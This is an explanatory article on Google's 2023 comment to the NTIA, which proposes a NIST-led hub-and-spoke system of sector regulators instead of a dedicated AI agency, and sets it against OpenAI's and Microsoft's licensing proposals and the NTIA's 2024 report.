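# Google's 2023 comment to the NTIA against a dedicated AI regulator

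## What was the government asking, and who wanted a new AI regulator?

On 12 June 2023 Google sent the US government a comment on how to hold companies accountable for the artificial intelligence they build and use. Google asked that existing regulators oversee AI, each in its own field and with help from a central technical body, "rather than a 'Department of AI'". The filing drew notice because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had both called the month before for a new agency to license the most capable AI models.

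### The request for comment

Google was answering an inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The NTIA can study a question, gather views and make recommendations, but it cannot impose rules on AI companies. On 13 April 2023 it published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2023), the government's daily journal of official notices. Anyone could answer its questions in writing, for the public record, by 12 June. The NTIA wanted the answers for a report, which it issued in March 2024.

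The agency used "AI accountability" in a fairly narrow sense. It wanted to know how outsiders, such as customers, regulators or job applicants rejected by an algorithm, could get reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. In a press release that June, the NTIA (2023) compared this to financial auditing, which gives people grounds to trust a company's accounts. The notice described two main tools, though the NTIA conceded that people use both terms loosely. An "assessment" is usually a company's own review of a system for risks, and an "audit" is usually an outside review, at one point in time, against accepted benchmarks. The agency also relayed critics' warning that too narrow an audit can create a false sense of assurance.

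Most of the 34 questions were about practical details. The NTIA asked what an audit should cover, at what stage in a system's life it should happen, who should pay for it, and whether trade secrets get in the way. It asked what records developers (who build a model) and deployers (who put it to use in a product or service) should have to keep. It also asked whether systems, especially riskier ones, should carry quality certificates on release.

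In question 26 of 34, the NTIA asked whether the lack of a federal AI law stood in the way of accountability. In question 30, it asked whether the rules should be "sectoral or horizontal, or some combination of the two", meaning whether they should differ by industry or apply to all industries. It also asked which agency or agencies should enforce a federal AI law, if one was desirable, and what resources they would need. None of the questions mentioned a new agency or a licence by name, so companies that wanted to argue about either had to do so in response to these broader questions.

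The NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments. Its eventual report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), attributed about 1,250 to individuals writing for themselves and about 175 to organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Companies and trade associations submitted 48% of the institutional comments, non-profit advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%. Industry therefore submitted about 84 comments, or about one in seventeen of the total.

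### What existing regulators and NIST could do

A sector regulator is an agency with legal power over one field, as the Food and Drug Administration has over medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration has over aircraft. By 2023, some federal agencies had been dealing with algorithms for years. The Federal Register notice cites the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on the risks of relying on models. That guidance called for critical review by objective and informed parties. The notice also cites the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's May 2022 guidance on how disability law applies to hiring software.

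Twelve days after the NTIA published its questions, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement. As Goodman summarises it, the four agencies described how automated systems can produce unlawful discrimination and committed themselves to enforcing existing law against it. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint published on 25 May 2023, gives the example of a bank, which may not discriminate by race or sex when it approves mortgages, even if a machine makes the decision. The joint statement is good evidence that existing law reaches many uses of AI. But it dealt with discrimination and bias, and it leaves open whether the same laws would reach other risks, such as a model that could help someone make a weapon.

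The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine an AI company or block the release of a model. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had called for in a 2020 law. The framework divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (decide who is responsible), "map" (find the risks in a given setting), "measure" (test for them) and "manage" (act on the results). It also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy, reliability and the control of harmful bias. The NTIA adopted that list for its inquiry.

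A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Goodman quotes a joint US and European document saying the framework is "not a compliance mechanism". The government could still give it some force through purchasing. Microsoft suggested an executive order requiring firms that sell federal agencies AI for critical decisions to attest that they follow the framework. The requirement would apply only to those suppliers.

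### Regulating uses and licensing models

The argument about agencies rested on a disagreement about whether the government should regulate the uses of AI or the models themselves. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with software that runs on a general-purpose language model. If the law regulates uses, the employment commission enforces job discrimination law against the employer, and the government doesn't have to examine the model. Under licensing, the developer needs permission before releasing the model, or even before training it, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

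IBM argued for the first approach at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to govern how AI is deployed in specific use cases rather than "regulating the technology itself", according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023). She argued that AI is a tool with many purposes, so the strictest rules should apply to the uses that pose the greatest risk to people. For those uses, she wanted compulsory impact assessments, including tests for bias. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, told the NTIA that it favoured risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law. Google's view was therefore not unusual in American industry.

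The case for licensing starts with frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Microsoft reported that despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of what a model could do only through controlled releases to users. If even the developer cannot tell in advance what a model can do, a regulator that waits for a harmful use may act too late. It is also unclear which sector regulator would be responsible for a danger that is not specific to one industry.

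### OpenAI's proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the same hearing. In his opening statement, he said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Altman was more direct when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him as wanting "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Under his proposal, the agency could revoke licences and would make sure that developers met safety standards.

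According to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing, Altman thought it more effective to define the threshold by what a model can do. A model able to persuade or manipulate people might fall in the strictest tier, and the ability to help create new biological agents was another possible test. He also wanted the scheme to reach beyond the United States. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he told the senators the country should go first, "but to be effective we do need something global".

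Six days later, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever took up the global part in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They thought projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually need oversight from a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This body could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this enforceable. The founders imagined that companies would first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily and that individual countries would then put them into law.

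The founders also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. By their account, then, the regime would not have covered anything OpenAI was selling at the time, so the company was offering to accept a burden only later. This does not make the proposal insincere, since it concerned systems the founders expected within a decade or so.

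OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), filed the same day as Google's, is milder than the testimony. Most of its six pages describe what the company already did, such as publishing documents on the risks of each new system and recruiting outsiders to probe models for faults before release. OpenAI expected a mature accountability system to have some parts that apply across sectors and others specific to each sector. It called the work of regulators in fields like medicine, education and employment "a critical part" of the landscape, and it strongly supported NIST's framework.

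Licensing comes in a short section at the end. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", a foundation model being one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. The scheme has three elements:

- Developers might have to disclose and register training runs that they expect to yield highly capable models, so that policymakers can see what is coming.
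- They could need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. As conditions, the government could require risk assessments before deployment and state-of-the-art security.
- The government could also impose licensing at the level of the computing provider, as a second means of enforcement.

OpenAI's NTIA comment listed air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields where licences are normal. It did not say who should issue licences for AI, and it did not ask for a new agency. Altman asked for one in his testimony, so OpenAI's and Google's positions were closer in their NTIA filings than the hearing suggested. OpenAI has since moved further from licensing. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the company wanted compulsory federal evaluations before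 release but did not want regulators to decide whether a model could be deployed.

### Microsoft's proposals

Microsoft published the most detailed plan for a new regulator. In its blueprint of 25 May, the company divided AI technology into layers and proposed different rules for each. The top layer is applications, the products people use, and Microsoft saw little need for new law there. It said that courts and agencies should apply existing laws, and that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration should hire more AI experts. It quoted with approval a Google white paper from the week before, which recommended that governments direct sector regulators to update their oversight for AI.

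For the models that applications are built on, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licensing and asked for a new agency to run it. A developer would notify the agency before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities. Experts inside and outside the company would test it at length, and monitoring would continue after release. Microsoft wanted these rules to apply to a small number of models and acknowledged that these would be hard to define. The computing power used in training is easy enough to measure, but it is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, and it becomes a worse one as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. A threshold based on capabilities would last longer but would require research that nobody had finished. Microsoft proposed to start with computing power and move to capabilities soon afterwards.

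The bottom layer is the data centres where developers train and run these models, and Microsoft wanted the government to license them too. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and follow rules modelled on the "know your customer" rules banks use to guard against money laundering. They might have to report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run, so that the regulator could check whether the developer had a licence.

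Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the same case in a speech. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* quotes him as saying, "We would benefit from a new agency here in the United States," and also notes that licensing could insulate established companies from competition. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, and it owned the Iowa data centre, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, where OpenAI had developed GPT-4. Few firms were better placed to qualify for either kind of licence, though the blueprint allows for smaller operators and for developers who want to build and license their own facilities. Microsoft and OpenAI were also not wholly independent of each other in supporting the idea. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described a multibillion-dollar investment by Microsoft that January, but stressed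 that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control it.

Microsoft's comment to the NTIA was 16 pages long. Torres's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability* lists six of its recommendations, the first of which is to build on NIST's framework. Microsoft again asked for rules that follow the layers of the technology, with existing law covering applications. It also wanted a public registry of high-risk systems, bigger budgets for regulators and better coordination between them. Google could have agreed with much of this. The three companies largely agreed that existing agencies should take the lead on hiring software, medical devices and bank lending. They disagreed about the few models at the frontier, and about whether anyone should need the government's permission to build or release one.

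Microsoft still supported a new AI regulator in September 2023, when it backed a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee where Altman had testified. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) specifically endorses the senators' plan for licensing under an independent oversight body.

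## What did Google propose instead?

Google proposed what it called a "hub-and-spoke" approach, combining existing regulators with a central technical body. Goodman cites the filing by page throughout the NTIA's report as the "Google DeepMind Comment", after the company's AI research laboratory. Those citations and the passages reporters quoted outline what Google asked for.

### The hub and the spokes

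In its filing, Google supported having a central agency like NIST "informing sectoral regulators overseeing AI implementation", as quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar*. As the hub, NIST would issue technical guidance to other agencies on managing AI risks, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*.

NIST could also run tests for other agencies. Goodman reports that since 2002 it has measured the accuracy of private companies' facial recognition software and has found differences in accuracy by race and gender. An agency that has to judge such software can use the results without building its own laboratory.

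The sector regulators, or spokes, would adapt the general guidance to their own fields. Something like this was already happening by early 2024, when the Labor Department's disability employment office and its partners, who knew about hiring, were adapting NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework for employers. Their version was meant to help employers include disabled people when they recruit with AI.

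The spokes would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because technical standards usually leave that open. For example, a standard may include a method for measuring whether a system makes more mistakes about women than about men, but no limit on how large a difference is tolerable. Goodman notes that standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions and may not be equipped to. She concludes that separate legal or regulatory requirements are necessary to set the norms and make companies follow them. Under Google's plan, the regulator for each field would set those requirements under the laws Congress had given it to enforce.

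Legal power would therefore stay with the spokes, the existing regulators. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reports Google's position that the necessary agencies already exist and should receive appropriate powers. That could require Congress to give some agencies new authority. The newspaper also pointed out that NIST cannot enforce rules without extra powers. In Google's wording, however, NIST only informs the regulators that set binding rules, so it would not need to enforce them itself. A regulator could presumably decide not to follow NIST's advice.

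Goodman quotes other commenters, researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago, who wanted a stronger hub: a "meta-agency" with technical and legal expertise in AI. It would lend that expertise to sector regulators, much as Google wanted NIST to do, but it would also write baseline safety regulations and enable reviews of whether AI systems comply with the law. Both proposals combined a central body with strong sector regulators, but they differed in how much authority the central body should have.

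### Why Google preferred sector regulators

One of the two reasons Google gave in the filing was expertise. It expected AI to raise distinct issues in financial services, health care and other regulated fields, and thought these would benefit from "the expertise of regulators with experience in those sectors". Judging an error rate requires knowledge of the setting. Wrongly flagging one payment in a hundred as fraud annoys a bank's customers, but people may die if a hospital system overlooks one emergency in a hundred.

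Regulators also need to know how well things worked before the AI arrived. Google's *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) argues that an AI system should be compared with the process it replaces, not with perfection. A health regulator, for example, would compare a diagnostic tool with the doctors who now make the diagnosis. A general AI agency could learn to make such comparisons, but it would have to hire people who understand medicine, lending, aviation and so on.

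The other reason was that Google expected a new agency to write "upstream rules", which apply to AI before it reaches a particular use. Google argued that these could not be adapted to the many settings where people use AI. Suppose an agency required every model to explain its answers in full. That might be sensible for a system that refuses mortgages but pointless for one that suggests film titles. A rule loose enough to suit both might do little for the mortgage applicant.

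This is a good argument against detailed, uniform rules for all AI. It is weaker against the licensing OpenAI and Microsoft described, because they wanted licences only for the most capable models, mainly to control dangers that aren't specific to one industry. A new agency could regulate only those models and leave mortgages to the existing regulators.

### An illustration: a loan model and a triage tool

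Suppose a developer releases a large foundation model (this example is not Google's). A bank adapts the model to read loan applications and recommend which to refuse. A hospital uses a tool built on the same model to read nurses' notes and rank emergency patients by urgency.

Under Google's plan, NIST might publish a method for checking whether a system's errors affect one group of people more than others, and advice on what records to keep. The bank, the hospital and their regulators could all use these, but NIST would not rule on either system.

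The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would be one of the agencies responsible for the loan model. Lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, and Goodman cites a May 2022 circular from the bureau on this duty when lenders rely on complex algorithms. If the bank could not give an applicant the actual reasons, the bureau could act against it, even if the model predicted defaults very well. Bank supervisors could separately ask whether the bank had checked the model properly before relying on it.

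The Food and Drug Administration would regulate the triage tool if it counts as a medical device. For many devices, the agency reviews evidence before the maker may sell them. It would assess whether the tool recognises urgent cases reliably enough for its intended use, and could keep it off the market if not. Google's plan therefore allows advance permission for a particular product and purpose where sector law already provides for it.

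Under a scheme like Microsoft's, a licensing agency would start with the developer. Before release, it would test the foundation model for dangerous capabilities and check the developer's security. If it refused a licence, neither the bank nor the hospital would get the model. But granting one would not establish that the bank lends fairly or that the hospital ranks patients safely. The consumer bureau and the Food and Drug Administration would still have to check that, as Microsoft expected. For a model below the licensing threshold, the two plans would work in much the same way, because the new agency would have no decision to make.

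The plans differ most when the fault lies in the shared model. If the model often misreads English written by people who learned the language late in life, both tools could inherit the weakness. Under Google's plan, the two regulators might discover it separately, although NIST could warn one about what the other had found. A licensing agency could catch the problem once, in the model itself, but it might also miss it if its tests concentrated on dangers such as help with weapons.

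### Risk, documentation and audits

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, Google encouraged accountability measures that were proportionate to risk and focused on the most likely ways AI could significantly affect society. It also asked the government to clarify how existing laws apply to AI. Because the sector regulators would oversee how organisations use AI, much of the burden would probably fall on deployers, such as the bank and the hospital in the example.

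Deployers can only carry that burden if developers tell them enough about the model. Google recommended model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model or the data behind it. A model card typically lists the model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. Google considered these cards useful to developers, users and regulators. Goodman also quotes Google as saying that expert reviewers, such as consumer protection bodies, should get further technical information "where appropriate".

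Google thought disclosures about an AI application should include the "general logic and assumptions" behind it. Google also called it good practice to name the inputs that usually influence the results most, and any that people might expect but that the developer left out, such as gender or race. For example, a bank could report that income and repayment history mattered most to its loan model and that race was not an input. This would help a regulator but would not prove the model was fair, because other inputs, such as an applicant's address, can stand in for race.

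Google's own record shows how much companies can leave out of such documents when they choose what to include. The model card for PaLM 2, which then powered Google's Bard chatbot, covered intended uses and known limitations but, as Goodman observes, lacked detail about the training data. Google had published no card for Bard itself when she was writing. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had built its training dataset. By contrast, BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience research project, came with a detailed card on its training data. Goodman complains that such differences make models hard to compare, and that an outsider cannot tell whether a gap reflects a company's decision or something about the system.

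According to Search Engine Journal, Google agreed that audits, assessments and certifications could give people grounds to trust an AI system, but warned that they are difficult to carry out because so many things affect a system's risks. It is less clear whether Google wanted the government to make them compulsory. Goodman lists the AI developer Anthropic among those who wanted some compulsory measures, and OpenAI among those who favoured voluntary commitments. She puts Google in neither list, but both lists only give examples.

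### Standards and trade-offs

Audits need something to measure against, and Google wanted the interested parties to develop technical standards by consensus. Goodman cites Google among the commenters who wanted people outside the AI industry to have more say in writing them. That would take some work, since she found that the published standards commenters mentioned would cost more than $1,700 to buy. She also found that the main international standards bodies usually take about three years to produce a new standard, and an AI product can change completely in that time.

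Google saw value in shared basic definitions but expected their application to vary by country, sector and use, and wanted them to have "room to evolve as the technology changes". Under the hub-and-spoke model, for example, NIST might define "fairness" in general terms, and the regulators for lending and medicine would work out what it requires in practice.

On pages 8 and 9, Google argued that some of the qualities people want from AI conflict with one another. Goodman lists three of these trade-offs without giving Google's examples, so the illustrations below are added:

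- **Data minimisation and accuracy.** Collecting less personal data protects privacy, but a medical system that has seen few records from a small ethnic group may serve that group badly.
- **Transparency and accuracy.** A simple scoring formula is easy to explain to a rejected applicant, but a complicated model may predict more accurately who will repay.
- **Transparency and security.** Publishing how a fraud detector works lets outsiders check it, and also teaches fraudsters how to avoid it.

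These conflicts are real, and NIST acknowledges them in its framework. They also support Google's case for sector regulators, since the right balance in fraud detection may be wrong in medicine. But a company can also cite these conflicts to avoid disclosing things it would rather keep private, so it matters who decides the balance. Mastercard told the NTIA that organisations are best placed to decide. In some cases lawmakers have already decided. For example, a lender must give a rejected applicant an explanation even if a less explainable model would be more accurate.

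Goodman cites page 3 of Google's comment among those supporting the view that a federal privacy law is necessary or important for trustworthy AI. Such a law would cover banks, hospitals and AI developers alike, so Google could accept common rules across industries, at least for personal data, while opposing a single agency for AI.

### Google's earlier positions

Google had been making similar arguments for at least three years. In May 2020, when the European Commission was considering new AI rules for high-risk sectors such as health care, energy and transport, Google responded with a 45-page submission. Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (2020) reports that Google asked the EU to rely on existing laws and cautioned against a single framework for such a varied technology. Google argued that many laws are broad enough to cover AI because they do not mention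 any particular technology. If regulators found gaps in dealing with "specific concrete problems", it said, they should add practical rules that build on existing ones.

In a 2020 paper on a regulatory framework, Google proposed something close to the hub-and-spoke model without using the name. It recommended broad guidance on good practice, with enough flexibility to write specific rules for each application. It also acknowledged that some problems come up across applications, including how to explain AI decisions, assess bias and keep systems safe. In the 2023 filing, Google assigned those problems to the hub.

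Google's earlier paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, gives more detail on what application-specific rules might contain. It suggested that governments and others specify what documentation would show that a company had taken due care over safety in a given setting. It also proposed certification marks for services that had passed specified tests in critical applications, and extra liability rules for specific high-risk uses. Some of these ideas could become quite demanding regulation, so Google's preference for sector rules didn't mean it opposed all regulation.

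In 2021, Google wrote in support of the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST was planning. The company thought such a framework could work within the limits of existing sector regulation and adapt to new technology more easily than fixed rules. Google had therefore made both parts of its later proposal about two years before the NTIA asked for comments.

In May 2023, Google's president of global affairs announced a white paper with a policy agenda for AI (Walker, 2023). Google recommended a mix of government rules, company self-regulation and input from non-governmental organisations, according to Search Engine Journal, and wanted regulation to keep AI in line with international standards. Google also stressed economics, arguing that countries had historically done best when they maximised access to technology "rather than trying to limit technological advancement".

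Given this history, Google probably didn't invent the hub-and-spoke model just to answer Altman's testimony, although the phrase "Department of AI" does look like a reply to the calls for a new agency. Google may still have been acting in its own interest, since relying on existing law was also more convenient for a company with AI in many of its products.

### Did Google oppose a new regulator?

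Kent Walker told the Washington Post in an interview about the filing that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator to oversee the licensing of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Bard. But he thought the government should look at the technology "more holistically", and that NIST was already well placed to take the lead, as Newsio recounts.

Google's filing opposed a department that would write rules for AI across the whole economy, so it is too strong to say that Google opposed any new AI regulator. A body that only licensed large language models would be much narrower, and could in principle work alongside the hub-and-spoke system. The consumer bureau would still deal with the bank's loan decisions, while the licensing body dealt with the developer of the underlying model.

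Walker's remark was far from an endorsement. He didn't offer a threshold for licensing, a list of tests or a design for the new body, all of which Microsoft had at least begun to sketch. A few weeks later, in comments to the White House, Google and IBM strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator", MeriTalk reported. That is consistent with Walker's remark if "super regulator" means an agency for all of AI. Google preferred to build on existing agencies, but Walker, its head of global affairs, was willing to consider an exception for the models that most concerned OpenAI and Microsoft.

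## How was the filing received, and would the model work?

The Washington Post first reported on Google's comment on 13 June 2023, the day after it was filed, according to Competition Policy International. CNBC then described Google and OpenAI as having "opposing ideas" about regulation, in an article that Newsio reposted. Microsoft declined to comment to CNBC, and OpenAI did not immediately reply. The Washington Examiner reported that the leading AI companies were giving the government conflicting advice.

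### How far apart the companies were

The reporters were mostly comparing Google's filing with what Altman had told the Senate and what Microsoft had published in May. The companies' positions look closer together once their NTIA filings are included:

| | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of NIST | Central body advising sector regulators | Build on its AI Risk Management Framework | Strong support for the framework |
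| Most uses of AI | Existing sector regulators | Existing law | Existing law and sector rules |
| Licences for the most capable models | Not part of the hub-and-spoke plan, though Walker thought the idea worth exploring | Yes, and for infrastructure providers | Yes, for future generations |
| New agency | No "Department of AI" | Yes, in its May blueprint | Not in its filing, but Altman asked for one in May |

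All three companies relied on NIST, and on existing law for most applications. They disagreed mainly about whether a new body should license the most capable models, and there might be only a handful of those. Microsoft singled out foundation models because many different applications can run on one of them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023).

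CNBC also quoted Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She asked whether existing authorities should handle AI in their own sectors or whether there should be "something centralized for all kinds of AI". CSET repeated the remark on its website. Toner didn't choose between the two in the remarks CNBC quoted. Her question fits the "Department of AI" that Google argued against better than it fits Microsoft's plan, which called for a central regulator for a few models and left nearly everything else to existing agencies.

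### Support from opposite directions

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, was one of the researchers CNBC presented as sharing Google's view. In a Twitter post about proposals for an "FDA for AI", she objected to regulating AI separately from other things. She agreed that AI systems need some kind of certification before deployment, but wanted the requirements to vary with each system's purpose. She thought the agencies that already regulate a field should keep and use their authority over it.

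The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported much the same arrangement because it wanted less certification. It complained that regulators tend to stress worst cases and treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". According to its *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, licensing before sale would delay or deny Americans benefits in health, transport, education and finance. Goodman lists the institute among the commenters who thought voluntary commitments to audits would be enough.

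Google's hub-and-spoke plan settles who should regulate AI but not how strictly. Bender, for example, would require software that ranks job applicants to be certified for hiring before any employer used it. The obvious agency to do this is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which does not currently approve products before sale and would presumably need new powers to do so. On R Street's reasoning, the vendor could sell the software first and answer for any discrimination afterwards. Google's plan is compatible with both approaches, so a reader who likes it because it sounds lenient or strict is making an assumption about what Congress and the agencies would do next.

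### Would anyone have to follow NIST's advice?

NIST can only advise, so the plan depends on sector regulators turning its advice into binding rules. In a comment to the NTIA from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023) argued that audits, assessments and certifications are not enough without direct regulation. They wanted the government to be able to review some high-risk systems before deployment and ban certain dangerous uses, neither of which NIST has the power to do.

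Google could reply that other agencies have such powers in their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does over medical devices. Conner and colleagues also wanted the president to order agencies to use all their existing legal authority over AI, which they could start doing without waiting for Congress. Goodman cites their comment on the value of a distinct government body, but they evidently did not want existing regulators to wait for one.

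Where no agency has the necessary power, Congress would have to act under either plan. Extending an existing agency's authority is probably quicker than setting up a new agency, which also needs a budget, a leader and staff. But if a dozen agencies have gaps in their powers, Congress might have to pass a dozen amendments, and a single law creating an AI regulator could be simpler.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, suggested using an existing agency as the central enforcer. The Washington Examiner quotes its view that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive practices across much of the economy, was best suited to take responsibility for AI accountability. The commission could then enforce rules where no specialised regulator was responsible. It could not cover everything, because its main statute exempts some businesses, such as banks.

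### Do the agencies have the expertise?

Google's main argument for sector regulators was that they know their fields, but these regulators may still know too little about AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, raised this problem even though it thought existing regulators were doing well. For instance, Garcia (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, praised the housing department for explaining how tenant-screening software can break fair housing law. But he warned that agencies may lack the resources to do their job and said they needed more staff, especially technologists.

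The cheapest remedy is to strengthen existing agencies. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, told the NTIA to rely on existing sector regulators while "equipping them to address new AI-related regulatory needs". Torres reports that Google also asked for investment in technical and human capacity.

Garcia wanted a hybrid in which existing regulators would keep dealing with harms in their own fields, and Congress would either create a central AI regulator or greatly expand an existing agency to serve as one. The central regulator would write and enforce rules, support the other agencies, look for gaps in the law and set standards for the government's own use of AI. Garcia argued that a central body would attract AI practitioners to public service and keep their expertise in one place.

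Garcia expected Google to welcome such a regulator. As evidence, he quoted a March 2023 blog post in which Walker called for "sound government policies" on AI. The quoted passage doesn't mention a new agency, and on the same day Garcia filed his comment, Google asked the NTIA not to create a "Department of AI."

A new regulator would have to compete for a small pool of specialists. Anthropic told the NTIA that the people skilled at red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults, worked mostly inside private AI companies, according to Search Engine Journal. This shortage is a good reason to put government specialists together in one place rather than scatter them across dozens of agencies, but that place could be NIST. Walker said the government would need experts who understand how the models work, OnMSFT reports, and he thought NIST could lead. The shortage does not settle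 whether a central body should also have the power to make rules.

### What about dangers that belong to no sector?

Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Bank regulators can make banks improve their defences, and health regulators can do something similar for hospitals. But neither has authority over the model's developer, which might not sell anything to banks or hospitals. NIST could test the model and warn people about it, but could not stop its release.

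Several commenters worried about risks of this general kind. The researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted their "meta-agency" partly to make sure someone paid attention to "generalizable risks of AI". The Future Society, a non-profit, feared that without rules across sectors, developers of general-purpose AI would compete by cutting corners on safety. Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, proposed dedicated oversight of how organisations buy, develop and use AI, and asked the government to consider a new independent agency or a cabinet-level post. Such oversight would probably increase demand for Credo AI's software, so it too had a commercial interest.

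Google's supporters could reply that the government could add some protections to the hub-and-spoke model without a licensing agency. This is a better reply than pointing out that hacking is already a crime, because criminal law mostly punishes the attacker after the damage. Anthropic, for example, suggested that developers report large training runs to regulators in confidence. It also wanted compulsory adversarial testing before release, which a body like NIST could organise. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went partway, requiring developers of certain models more capable than any yet released to disclose information to the federal government.

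These measures would give officials earlier warning, but Google's hub would not have the legal power to block a model's release if tests showed it was too dangerous. This is the most serious gap in the plan. Google later gave such dangers more attention, raising concerns in its June 2026 policy paper about models assisting cyberattacks and dangerous biological research, according to Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

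### Would a single agency do better?

The Washington Examiner reported that critics of a single agency shared Google's worry that general rules would suit many uses of AI poorly. These critics added that an agency covering every use might spread its resources too thinly. They also feared that licensing would strengthen established companies and discourage open-source developers, who publish their work for others to use and change.

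Licensing only the most capable models would avoid much of the problem of fit, but it could make regulatory capture more likely, meaning that the agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. An agency with five licensees would depend on them for much of its information, and some of its staff would probably come from them or hope to work for them later. A medicines regulator depends less on any one manufacturer because it deals with so many.

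Garcia rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed. He argued that an expert regulator could balance the interests of established firms and newcomers by deciding when to enforce a requirement. He also expected an agency with authority across many sectors to give innovation more weight, particularly if Congress wrote that into its mandate. His argument shows that a well-run agency need not favour large companies. It is weaker evidence that a real agency would resist them, since a regulator free to relax requirements for newcomers could also relax them for Google.

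Regulatory capture is a risk under the hub-and-spoke model too. Sector regulators face pressure from the industries they oversee, and large companies can send more people than anyone else to the meetings where experts draft technical standards. Garcia wanted officials to take an active part in writing assessments so that private firms could not hijack them. Conner and colleagues quoted a similar warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group, that relying on audits could further entrench the technology industry's power. Companies would probably find it harder to capture twenty agencies than one, but agencies with few AI specialists may be easier to mislead.

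### Google's commercial interest

Google told the NTIA that new regulations should not hinder Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate, all of which use AI, as Torres reports. An agency with authority over all AI could have regulated them all. Under hub-and-spoke, it is unclear which sector regulator would oversee a search engine. Garcia's comment illustrates this gap, since he wanted Congress to create a regulator for online platforms, partly to oversee AI in social media, search and online shopping. Google's plan therefore worked best for industries that already had a specialised regulator, and Google's largest business was not in one of them. General laws, such as consumer protection and competition law, would still have applied.

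Google may also have worried about how regulation would affect open models. Axios observed that Microsoft and OpenAI, which relied largely on closed systems, had driven much of the AI debate in Washington, while Google and Meta had promoted more open systems. A licensing scheme could make open release much harder, because a developer cannot easily withdraw a model that anyone can download.

But licensing could also have benefited Google, which had the money and staff to qualify, because a costly application process would have burdened smaller competitors more. Microsoft and OpenAI stood to gain in the same way, so we cannot judge which plan was better from the companies' motives. Bender and MITRE also supported existing regulators, and neither had a search engine to protect. Google's commercial interest is still a good reason to check its plan for convenient omissions, such as the lack of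 a regulator for online platforms.

### What the NTIA concluded in March 2024

Goodman's report for the NTIA cites Google's hub-and-spoke model in a footnote, along with several rival proposals: the meta-agency, Public Knowledge's hybrid and Microsoft's licensing regulator. She took the comments as evidence of interest in building federal capacity to deal with AI and coordinate the agencies, and even Google had asked for some kind of central body.

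She accepted much of Google's case for sector regulation. She saw "strong arguments for sectoral regulation", since finding and reducing the risks of AI in health, education, employment, finance or transport often takes specialised knowledge. Like Google, she wanted a central body to support sector regulators and stricter requirements where risks were higher. When the NTIA released the report, its head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that "high risk" would look different in different sectors, according to Axios.

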